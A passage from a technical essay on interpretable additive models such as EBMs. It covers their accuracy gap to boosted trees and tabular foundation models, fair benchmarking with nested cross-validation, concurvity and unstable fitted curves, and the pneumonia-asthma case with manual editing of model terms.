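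The exclusions weaken the result more than the choice of test does. Dimitriadis and colleagues dropped 12 datasets because both models had a negative R-squared in the held-out region, three because neither model predicted well even on ordinary test data, and three because both models still had an R-squared above 0.9. These rules depend partly on the outcome of the experiment. According to the paper's supplementary table, CoGA2M had the smaller fall on only 6 of the 18 excluded datasets. Including them, it had the smaller fall on 24 of 40, which could easily happen by chance.

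On two of the excluded datasets, cpu-act and cpu-small, CoGA2M's R-squared fell to about −111 and −232, while LightGBM's fell to about −5.7 and −5.5. Products of splines can take extreme values where there are no data to constrain them, whereas tree predictions usually stay near the range of the training outcomes. Including these two datasets would make the average strongly favour LightGBM.

This evidence suggests that a smooth additive model may cope better than boosted trees with a moderate gap in the data, but can also fail much more severely. Limiting its predictions to the range of the training outcomes would prevent the worst failures. The finding may not apply to EBMs, whose curves are made of flat steps like those of LightGBM. Billa and colleagues tested EBMs under a different shift, in which the training data lacked one quarter of the outcome range. The EBM, symbolic regression and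 IGANN remained the best of the readable regression methods, but again the comparison included no black box.

### The gap in October 2026

The most useful current comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. They checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They excluded data for which a random split would be unsuitable, such as records that change over time. For most models, they tested a default configuration, 200 random ones, and an ensemble of the configurations. Each model's developers helped with its settings where possible, and the EBM's developers supplied its search space.

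The leaderboard's main score is Elo, a rating system that began in chess. Here, two models "play" each other on a dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If the models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% expected win rate against the other, and a model with a 400-point lead has a 91% expected win rate. The scale is defined so that a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

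Elo takes no account of the size of a win. If one model had an error of 10.00 on every dataset and another had 10.01, the first would win every time and have a far higher rating, although nobody would notice the difference in use. The leaderboard therefore also reports improvability, which measures how much lower the error could be with the best model for each dataset:

$$\text{improvability} = \frac{\text{model's error} - \text{lowest error of any model}}{\text{model's error}}$$

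A model with an error of 10 on a dataset has an improvability of 20% if the best model's error is 8. The leaderboard averages improvability over the datasets.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a new tabular foundation model, reproduces the full leaderboard as of October 2026. The table shows the two leading foundation models with default settings and the other models after tuning and ensembling. APLR is an additive method that builds its terms from piecewise linear functions.

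| Model | Elo, all datasets | Improvability, all | Elo, regression | Improvability, regression | Elo, classification | Improvability, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 | 0.7% | 1,920 | 5.7% |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 3.3% | 2,269 | 1.0% | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,515 | 10.6% | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 | 16.4% | 1,302 | 22.1% |
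| APLR | 1,185 | 22.3% | 1,036 | 17.9% | 1,237 | 23.8% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% | 435 | 38.7% | 1,070 | 32.1% |

#### Against boosted trees

LightGBM leads the EBM by 156 Elo points, so it should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets. But the EBM's error is only roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's. The best model's error averages 79.4% of the EBM's and 82.9% of LightGBM's, and 82.9 / 79.4 is about 1.04. The 4% is approximate because it comes from dividing averages over many datasets, but its order of magnitude is right.

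The same calculation gives a difference in error of about 3.5% for classification and 7% for regression. For binary classification, the error is one minus the AUC, so if an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, a 3.5% difference would put LightGBM at about 0.903. In regression, LightGBM should win on about 89% of datasets. That estimate is based on only 13 datasets, and the lower error bar for the EBM's regression rating is 190 points long.

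The EBM also recovers most of the accuracy that a linear model loses relative to LightGBM. Linear models have an improvability of 33.8%. LightGBM's is 16.7 percentage points lower and the EBM's is 13.2 points lower, which is almost four fifths of the same reduction. EBMs normally include some terms for pairs of features, so a model with only single-feature curves would presumably recover less.

#### Against foundation models

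The gap between the EBM and the leading foundation models is much larger. By the same approximation, the EBM's error is about 22% higher than LimiX-2's overall, 19% higher than Kumo-Tabular's in regression and 23% higher than LimiX-2's in classification. Where an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, LimiX-2 would have about 0.919. LightGBM now trails LimiX-2 too, with an error about 17% higher overall.

In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that boosted trees were still strong contenders and that foundation models did best on smaller datasets. By October 2026, LightGBM's best entry ranked 25th of 99 and the EBM's ranked 58th, although many entries are versions of the same model. When Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, XGBoost and CatBoost were natural choices for the strongest competitor. Their finding still describes the gap to boosted trees reasonably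 well, but it doesn't show that readable models match the best black boxes now available.

The lead may be smaller on less tidy data. *TabAbax* also gives results for BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes splits by group and by time, and more tables with over 100,000 rows. The foundation model Causilo should beat tuned and ensembled LightGBM on about 89% of TabArena's datasets but only 74% of BeyondArena's. The BeyondArena tables don't include an EBM, so they don't show how much accuracy a readable model loses on such data.

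### Measuring the cost on one's own data

An average over 51 datasets is a poor guide to any particular one, because the additive model will lose no accuracy on some and miss a strong interaction on others. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, using additive models as an intermediate step, and carefully measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. The comparison should include logistic or linear regression, an additive model, boosted trees and a tabular foundation model.

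The builder should first limit the readable model to a size that people will read. Billa and colleagues, for example, capped their decision trees at a depth of six because deeper trees would have had hundreds or thousands of nodes. For an EBM, the equivalent is a cap on the number of pairs. Without one, tuning may select a model with 200 heatmaps, and the comparison will measure the accuracy lost to a restriction that doesn't make the model readable.

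#### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of settings separate from the final test:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside for testing.
2. Use cross-validation within the other four folds to choose each model's settings.
3. Retrain each model with its chosen settings on all four folds, and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until every fold has served as the test fold.

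Without this separation, the model with more trials gets an unfair advantage. Suppose 200 configurations are equally good, but their validation AUCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the errors are independent, the best configuration will look about 0.014 better than it is. With ten configurations, the figure is about 0.008. Someone who tries 200 configurations of LightGBM and ten of an EBM, then reports the best validation scores, would find a gap of about 0.006 between two equally good models.

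*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, follows this design. It searches for settings separately within each outer fold and fits every data transformation on the training part alone. Using test cases to scale a feature or fill in missing values would leak information into training. Tuning and refitting the selected models took 95% of the benchmark's roughly 5,300 hours of computing, but a single dataset and a few models need only a tiny fraction of that.

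Random folds are suitable only if future cases will resemble past ones. If one patient has several rows, they all belong in the same fold. If the model will predict next year's outcomes, it should be trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

#### The same effort for both models

Unequal tuning seems to have affected one comparison of IGANN and EBMs. A study by IGANN's developers found that IGANN could outperform EBMs, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues later found that the EBM often predicted better, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which gave the EBM no interactions.

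The October 2026 leaderboard shows how much the settings can matter. These are rough error differences, calculated from improvability over all 51 datasets:

| Comparison | EBM's error relative to LightGBM's |
|---|---|
| Both with default settings | 1% higher |
| Both tuned and ensembled | 4% higher |
| Default EBM, tuned and ensembled LightGBM | 6% higher |
| Tuned and ensembled EBM, default LightGBM | 1% lower |

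A report can make either model look better by tuning only that one. Each model should get a similar number of tuning trials or a similar amount of computing time. A foundation model that works without tuning is an exception, since people would use its default version.

A builder should also use ensembling on both sides of the comparison or on neither. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) describes a common method, which trains 100 random configurations and then builds an average of their predictions by repeatedly adding whichever model reduces the validation error most. A model can be added more than once, which gives it more weight.

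For regression, an average of several EBMs is still an EBM, as with bagging, although it includes every feature pair used by any of them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average remains additive if the software averages log-odds scores. If it averages probabilities, the plots generally no longer add up to the model's log-odds, because the logistic function is curved. If the final model has to be readable, the builder should average the scores and test that version.

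#### Paired differences and a decision

Some test folds are harder than others for every model, so the builder should subtract the two scores within each fold before averaging. In an invented example, a lender has 10,000 past borrowers with known outcomes, split into five folds of 2,000. It compares an EBM with at most ten pairs to a black box. In each fold, inner cross-validation chooses either LightGBM or a foundation model as the black box, so the test results don't influence the choice. The lender plans to approve the 80% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, so it also counts the defaults among the 1,600 borrowers each model would approve in each fold.

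| Test fold | EBM, AUC | Black box, AUC | Difference | EBM, defaults | Black box, defaults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.007 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.009 | 88 | 85 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.004 | 79 | 78 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.011 | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.009 | 83 | 80 | 3 |
| Average or total | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.008 | 420 | 404 | 16 |

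The black box has a higher AUC than the EBM in every fold, by an average of 0.008. These differences have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so the gap is probably real. Comparing only the two averages and their spreads could make the models look tied, because the EBM's AUC varies between folds with a standard deviation of 0.011, which is larger than the gap.

The usual standard error would still be too small, because any two training sets share most of their rows. A common correction multiplies the variance of the differences by 1/5 + 1/4 instead of 1/5, where 1/4 is the size of the test fold divided by the size of the training set. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.003 to 0.013 for the difference in AUC, and about 2 to 30 for the total difference in defaults.

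The lender can't decide from the AUC difference alone, because AUC doesn't measure money or take the lender's cutoff into account. Suppose each default costs 6,000 euros and the lender expects 10,000 similar applicants a year. The black box would prevent about 16 more defaults a year than the EBM, saving about 96,000 euros. Before running the test, the lender estimated that validating the black box, explaining its rejections and handling disputes would cost an extra 150,000 euros a year. The black box would have to prevent 25 more defaults a year to cover that extra cost. The best estimate therefore favours the EBM, but the interval includes 25, so more data could reverse the decision.

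If the black box had prevented 60 defaults instead, it would have saved 360,000 euros, and the restriction would have been expensive. The lender could then check whether adding more pairs or using a hybrid model would close the gap for less money than switching to the black box.

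## Checking whether the fitted curves can be trusted

A test score measures only how well the sum of the curves predicts. Two additive models can therefore have the same AUC but imply different reasons for rejecting the same applicant. Cross-validation can't detect this difference, so the curves need separate checks.

### Constants and centring

Adding 3 to the whole income curve and subtracting 3 from the whole age curve doesn't change any predictions, but it makes income seem to raise everyone's risk and age seem to lower it. Centring each curve so that it averages zero over the training data prevents such shifts.

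The builder can check whether each feature's curve is centred by averaging the feature's contributions over the training rows. If the average isn't zero, the sign of a contribution doesn't show whether it is above or below average. To compare two fits, the builder should centre both on the same rows. Otherwise, a sample with richer applicants would shift the income curve up or down even if its shape were identical.

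### Correlated features and concurvity

Centring doesn't help when features depend on one another. Concurvity occurs when a sum of functions of the other features can imitate some function $h_i$ of feature $i$:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$$

Zhang, Martinelli and John point out that any multiple $\Delta$ of this function can then move between the curves with almost no effect on the predictions:

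$$\sum_{d} f_d(x_d) \approx \big[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{j\neq i}\big[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big]$$

Identical features are the extreme case. Suppose a lender records income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax office, and the two figures always agree in the training data. Each additional 10,000 euros lowers the log-odds of default by 2. These three models fit equally well:

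| Model | Slope, form | Slope, tax office | Effect if both rise | Effect if only the form figure rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −3 | −2 | +1 |

Backfitting with simple averages would give model A, and an EBM would give roughly model B. A neural additive model could give any of the three, depending on its random start. Model C's plots suggest that declaring a higher income raises the risk. The models agree only when an applicant's two figures match. The sum of the two curves is the same in all three models, so the lender can safely report it as the effect of income.

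Correlations between the raw features can miss cases where the other features can reproduce one feature's curve. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and $x_2 = |x_1|$, their correlation is zero, yet the curve $|x_1|$ equals $x_2$ exactly. A better check is to predict the values of one fitted curve from the other features with an additive model. An R-squared near 1 means that the other features can closely reproduce the curve.

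Pfeuffer and colleagues add that concurvity can arise even between independent features if the networks are flexible enough to pass through every training point. Enough data removes that kind of concurvity, but not concurvity between features that determine each other.

#### Two explanations with almost the same error

Zhang and colleagues simulated seven features, several of which depend on others. The formula for the outcome uses only $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$. But $x_5$ is $x_3^2$ plus a little noise, so the formula's $x_5^3$ term is close to $x_3^6$.

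A neural additive model trained on the three correct features had a test error (RMSE) of 0.528 (standard deviation 0.012 over five runs), and one trained on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_6$ had an error of 0.539 (standard deviation 0.009). Because of noise in the outcome, even a perfect model would have an error of 0.5. Test error therefore barely distinguishes the two models, although the first attributes part of the outcome to $x_5$ and the second attributes it to $x_3$.

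The second explanation is partly right. In the simulation, $x_3$ produces $x_5$, so changing $x_3$ would also change the outcome. Someone who wants to know which features enter the formula directly should prefer the first model, but they can't identify it from the test error.

### A penalty on concurvity

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose adding a penalty to the training error. It is a constant $\lambda$ times the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

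$$R = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

They argue that if every pair of curves is uncorrelated, no curve can be an exact sum of the others, so exact concurvity is impossible. The penalty works with any additive model that gradient descent can train, including neural additive models.

On California house prices, they trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it. In the networks without it, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With the penalty, both features had small contributions, and each feature's importance varied less between random starts. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

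In a separate set of runs, the average correlation fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the test error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this a good trade. But in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, replacing straight lines with curves had lowered the error on this dataset by only 0.17, so the penalty cancels roughly a third of that improvement.

#### What the penalty can hide

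With two identical features, the penalised model uses one and ignores the other, and the random start determines which. Each plot looks clear, but another run may show the opposite. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the model more often picked the feature that mattered, though not always.

The penalty can also remove a real effect. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The true contributions are correlated, so a model that learns them is penalized. If the curves are straight lines, the only way to make them uncorrelated is to flatten one. The best such model is $1.9x_1$, which still explains 95% of the variance but shows no effect of $x_2$. Pfeuffer and colleagues point out more generally that decorrelation changes the quantity being estimated. It removes the part of an effect that the other features can predict, even if that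 part is real.

Zero correlation doesn't imply independence either. In one of Siems and colleagues' tests, the penalty lowered the correlation between two curves from 0.92 to −0.03, but the second curve was still close to the absolute value of the first. The researchers suggest that the model had learned how the features were related.

Zhang and colleagues see such leftover dependence as a problem. Their example is

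$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$$

with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As they raised $\lambda$, the curves became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way, so a reader still couldn't separate the two contributions. They suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

They also describe the individual effects in this example as sloping downward, but the direction depends on how one splits the function into individual effects and an interaction. Since $\min(x_1,x_2)$ equals $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2 - \tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$, one can write the same function with individual slopes of +0.4 and a different interaction. Purification would also give rising curves.

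### Missing interactions that look like curves

Correlated features can make an interaction look like two single-feature effects. Suppose the outcome is the product $x_1x_2$ of two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. The product can be written as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12x_1^2 + \tfrac12x_2^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The last term varies little because the features are nearly equal, so two U-shaped curves explain about 99% of the variance. According to these curves, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 always adds 2 to the outcome. The true change is $2x_2$, which can be zero or negative.

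The builder can look for this by adding a pair term for the two most correlated features and checking whether their curves change shape. This check is useful even when the overall score is good, since few rows in this example have very different values of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

It may also be unclear whether a model is additive, for example when a vendor supplies only the plots and a way to get predictions. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) uses a test that needs four predictions. The test swaps one feature's value between two cases. In an additive model, the two cases' scores (log-odds, for a yes-or-no outcome) add up to the same total before and after the swap. If the totals differ, that feature interacts with others, and its curve depends on the values chosen for them.

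### Different algorithms, different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared additive models from several algorithms on ten classification datasets. The best four were EBMs, XGBoost limited to one split per tree, splines, and FLAM, which penalises every change in a curve's height. Their average AUCs were all between 0.864 and 0.866.

The curves differed far more. On data about reoffending in Florida, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, but a variant of the EBM that always splits on whichever feature reduces the error most, instead of rotating through the features, showed almost none. The two models had AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745, with standard deviations of at least 0.015. The spline also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while FLAM showed no effect. Someone who fitted only one of these models could have confidently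 published a conclusion that conflicts with the curves of another equally accurate model.

#### Sparse models and rare groups

The best-first EBM is sparse, meaning that it relies on few features. Chang and colleagues compared its loss with that of the ordinary EBM:

| Dataset | Everyone | White people | A small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | +0.5% | 0.0% | +6.5% (31 Asian defendants) |
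| Income | +5.3% | +5.2% | +19.1% (271 people listed as "other") |

The reoffending figures are weak evidence because 31 people is a very small sample and because the sparse model did 2.3% better on the 11 Native American defendants. On the income data, the sparse model was worse for everyone.

A cleaner test removed only race from the ordinary EBM for income. The overall loss rose by 0.15%, while the loss for the 311 people in the dataset's American Indian and Eskimo category rose by 5.6%. That group is about 1% of the data, so its extra loss raises the total by only about 0.04%, which is easy to miss in an overall score. The builder should compute the error separately for each group that matters. A flat curve for race in a sparse model doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because the model may capture its effect through correlated features.

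#### Testing with a known answer

The true curves in real data are unknown, so Chang and colleagues also built datasets with known curves. They kept the real features, replaced the outcomes with ones simulated from a known additive model, and checked how closely each algorithm recovered that model's curves. Each algorithm tended to do best when the known model came from that same algorithm. Splines recovered smooth curves well but did poorly on curves with jumps.

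They scored each algorithm by its worst result across the different kinds of known model, on a scale from 0 for the worst algorithm in the comparison to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. They recommend tree-based models, but they also based this on accuracy and on finding anomalies. On recovery alone, the EBM scored only slightly higher than splines.

This test also casts doubt on one of Chang and colleagues' own examples. In real intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, which they attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these values. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models' curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. Treatment may still explain the dips in the real data, but their appearance in an EBM isn't enough to establish that.

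#### Later evidence

Di Cecco found much closer agreement in 2026. On California house prices, four additive methods produced similar centred curves, although one used bagged trees and the others used neural networks in different ways. The trees' stepped curves followed the same profiles as the networks' smooth ones.

This doesn't overturn the 2021 result, since it covers one dataset and none of the deliberately sparse models. The choice of features may also have helped. Siems and colleagues used totals, such as bedrooms and households per district, which all rise with district size. Di Cecco used averages, such as rooms and occupants per household, which depend less on size. Replacing totals with ratios is an easy way to reduce concurvity before fitting a model.

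Di Cecco also shows why the curves have to be fitted together. Networks trained separately on one feature each, then combined with a linear model, had a mean squared error of 0.499, compared with 0.380 for backfitting. Each separate curve includes part of the effects of correlated features, so their sum counts those effects more than once. Chang and colleagues tested a similar method, which uses the average outcome at each value of a feature, and it scored 1 out of 100 on recovery. Such plots describe the data, but it would be misleading to present them as the effects of individual features.

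### Curves where there are no data

Most software draws each curve across the feature's full range, even where there are few cases. An EBM extends its last step as a flat line, while a spline may continue its last slope. Chang and colleagues found that splines were overconfident where data were scarce, including in the curve for length of stay. A histogram under each curve shows where the data are sparse.

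Histograms of single features don't show which combinations of features are missing from the training data. A lender may have many applicants aged 22 and many with 25 years of credit history, but none with both. The model will still score an applicant with both by adding the two contributions. When Dimitriadis and colleagues tested models on regions cut out of the training data, their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM in the main comparison, but it still lost some. Before relying on a prediction, the builder can count how many training cases are close to the new case on all the important features at once.

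### What an uncertainty band leaves out

An uncertainty band shows how much a curve would vary if someone refitted the same kind of model to new data. It doesn't include uncertainty about which model to choose. In the example with two income columns, an EBM would split the effect almost equally between them on every resample. Both curves would have narrow bands around a slope of −1, although slopes of −2 and 0 fit the data equally well.

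The bands that Fang and colleagues calculate without resampling also rest on assumptions. They require an additive relationship without jumps, noise with the same variance everywhere, and a minimum density of data throughout the features' range. Because of the density requirement, no feature can duplicate another, and the guarantee is weaker in sparse tails. If the model omits an interaction, more data will narrow the band around the wrong curve.

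Centring also affects the band, which then shows uncertainty about differences from the average but leaves out uncertainty about the overall level. A 95% band usually applies to each value of the feature separately. If a curve had 20 independent steps, the chance that all 20 intervals contained the true heights would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. A single step just outside the band is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

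### Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

A curve shows how the model's score changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same, but the others may change too. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from exercise and weight. Its exercise curve falls by 0.5 points per weekly hour, and its weight curve rises by 1 point per kilogram. If an extra hour of exercise also lowers weight by half a kilogram, the predicted blood pressure falls by 1 point in total, twice what the exercise curve shows.

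*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) handles this with a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. The method fits a separate readable model for each variable, using only that variable's direct causes as inputs. To answer a what-if question, it changes one variable and passes the predicted consequences along the arrows. The answer depends on the graph, and Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that in practice nobody can confirm a graph is exactly right.

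A missing feature causes a different error. If the outcome depends on $x$ and $z$ but the model includes only $x$, Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the fitted curve approaches

$$f_x(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[f_z(z) \mid x\big]$$

The second term is the part of $z$'s effect that $x$ predicts. Because of this term, a model without location would estimate a balcony's value at about 333 euros instead of 200 in the earlier example of six flats.

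The asthma curve in the pneumonia model was wrong in this way because it included the effect of more aggressive care. Resampling would have reproduced the same curve. To find such errors, someone has to know how the data arose or run an experiment.

### Looking at many good models

The builder can examine the whole Rashomon set of near-optimal additive models instead of defending one set of curves. A two-feature example shows how quickly this set grows as the features become more correlated. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the features and the noise each have a variance of 1. The table shows the range of slopes for $x_1$ among linear models whose mean squared error is within 1% of the minimum.

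| Correlation | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest slope | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.29 | −1.24 |
| Highest slope | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.71 | 3.24 |

At a correlation of 0.99, $x_1$ raises the outcome in every good model, but the size of the effect varies from model to model. At 0.999, $x_1$ raises the outcome in some good models and lowers it in others.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate this set for full additive models:

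1. Divide each feature into bins, so that a model is a list $\omega$ of heights.
2. Find the best heights $\omega_c$ and set a limit on the loss, for example 1% above the lowest.
3. Find the largest ellipsoid whose points almost all stay within the limit. Its equation is $(\omega-\omega_c)^\top Q\,(\omega-\omega_c) \le 1$, where the matrix $Q$ sets its shape and training adjusts both $Q$ and the centre.
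4. To study simpler models in which neighbouring bins share a height, take a slice through the ellipsoid instead of starting again.

On three datasets, the third step took between 300 and 1,100 seconds, while each slice took less than a thousandth of a second.

The ellipsoid gives a range for each feature's importance. In diabetes data, glucose was the most important feature in all the good models, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which one the builder picks. The ellipsoid also shows whether a strange detail in a curve is stable. In the intensive-care data, the curve for a measure of oxygen in the blood dropped sharply near 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the drop, and some of the others had an upward jump instead.

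Zhong and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of patients in that bin, about 0.012% of the data. Chang and colleagues found a drop at 332 in the same dataset and attribute it to missing values. They say doctors usually don't measure this value in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Filling the gaps this way would put many patients in the bin, but 0.012% of roughly 24,500 patients is about three. The two papers may have prepared or binned the data differently. Counting the patients in the bin where the curve drops would show which explanation applies.

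Finding the drop in 7,012 models shows only that the data allow both shapes. It doesn't mean that the drop has a 70% chance of being real, because the share of models with the drop depends on the chosen loss limit and on how the software samples the ellipsoid.

Refitting on resamples is easier but covers less of the set of good models. Zhong and colleagues found that models from resampled data can be too similar to represent it. For neural models, *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists other ways to produce alternative fits, such as changing the random start, perturbing the weights or switching off units at random. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that retraining finds only the good models the chosen procedure can reach. The explanation is unstable if the refits disagree, but other good explanations may exist even when they agree.

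### A checklist

These checks are in order, starting with the easiest:

1. Refit the model on about 50 resamples and plot all the centred curves together. If a person has several rows, resample people instead of rows. For a neural model, change the random start each time too. Bends that move or disappear between refits are probably noise.
2. Refit with a different kind of algorithm, such as a spline model if the first was an EBM. Di Cecco treats disagreement where data are plentiful as a warning sign. A smooth model will blur a real jump, however, so disagreement about a jump needs the last check.
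3. Drop each of the strongly correlated features in turn, restoring it before dropping the next. If the error stays the same whichever one is missing, the data can't separate their effects, and the builder should report their combined contribution. If the error rises only when one particular feature is missing, that feature carries information the others lack. The remaining curves absorb part of the dropped feature's effect, so these refits are for diagnosis and shouldn't replace the model.
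4. Plot the number of cases under every curve, and grey out stretches with too few to support a conclusion. For pair terms, plot the cases on the heatmap. Count the cases inside any jump separately, because a large group at exactly one value often comes from filled-in missing data.
5. Plant a known effect. Keep the real features, replace the curve in question with a flat line, simulate new outcomes from the altered model, and refit. If the jump or bend reappears, the algorithm can produce it without any real effect. Then repeat the test with the jump included. If the refitted curve misses it, the method couldn't have found such an effect in the real data, and a flat curve there doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

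## How people read, correct and misread these models

A curve can pass every stability check and still be wrong for the decision it is meant to support. Someone has to notice this and decide whether to change the model. The best-documented example comes from a model of pneumonia deaths.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using them on real patients, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

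A less accurate method in the same project produced if-then rules, one of which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's purpose was to predict risk before admission, and a model with this rule could lead hospitals to send asthmatic patients home, where their risk would be much higher.

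The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma column, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive care and so looked safe. Test data would not have revealed such errors, because the patients in it had received the same care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight and change it.

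Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. About 11% of the patients had died.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The comparison includes no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, describes the additive model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s. The gap between the GA2M and logistic regression is partly due to doctors having cut each continuous feature into ranges for the logistic regression. When the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

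The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two effects have the same cause as the asthma effect, and they recommend investigating before editing the terms. The heart-rate curve was odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently coded every normal rate as zero.

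If the model were a black box, a modern post-hoc method such as SHAP would probably still show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, since the effect is strong and belongs to one feature. The additive model's advantage is that its 56 plots are the whole model, so a doctor can check all of it by reading them. In his slides in *Explanation & Interpretability*, Caruana recommends post-hoc methods for a model that someone else trained and a readable model for people who train their own.

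### What an edit repairs

Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Zero is the cautious choice, but it gives asthmatic patients an average risk for that term, which is probably still too low. The records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment to estimate the right value. A doctor has to estimate it or find other data.

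Editing one term also leaves the others unchanged, which is a problem if they carry the same information. Suppose a hospital records both asthma and inhaler use, and exactly the same patients have both. In this invented example, the model's constant is −2.0, and the two features together lower the log-odds of death by 0.8, with each term measured relative to patients with neither.

| Version of the model | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Predicted risk for an asthmatic patient |
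|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.4 | −0.4 | 5.7% |
| Asthma term set to zero | 0 | −0.4 | 8.3% |
| Asthma column dropped, model refitted | none | −0.8 | 5.7% |
| Both terms set to zero | 0 | 0 | 11.9% |

Setting the asthma term to zero removes half of the error on the log-odds scale. Dropping the asthma column and refitting removes none of it, because the inhaler term absorbs the whole effect, and the model no longer has an asthma plot where a reader could notice the problem. If the features overlap only partly, the remaining feature absorbs less of the effect. In the pneumonia data, chronic lung disease would probably absorb some of the asthma effect.

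Refitting without a feature makes sense when that feature won't be available in use, since the other features should then predict what they can. When the pattern itself is harmful, keeping the feature and editing its term is better. For example, after editing the asthma term, the builder can compare the average scores of asthmatic patients with those of otherwise similar patients. If the asthmatic patients still score lower, another term needs editing too, possibly a pair term that includes asthma.

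### Editing a curve by hand

An EBM stores each curve as a table of heights, so editing a curve only requires changing numbers. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a graphical editor for people who don't write code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, set it to zero or make it monotonic (only rising or only falling).

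For the monotonic option, the software uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest monotonic curve and gives more weight to bins with more cases. Here is an invented stretch of a curve for fever:

| Temperature (°F) | 103–104 | 104–105 | 105–106 | 106–107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Fitted height | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Monotonic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

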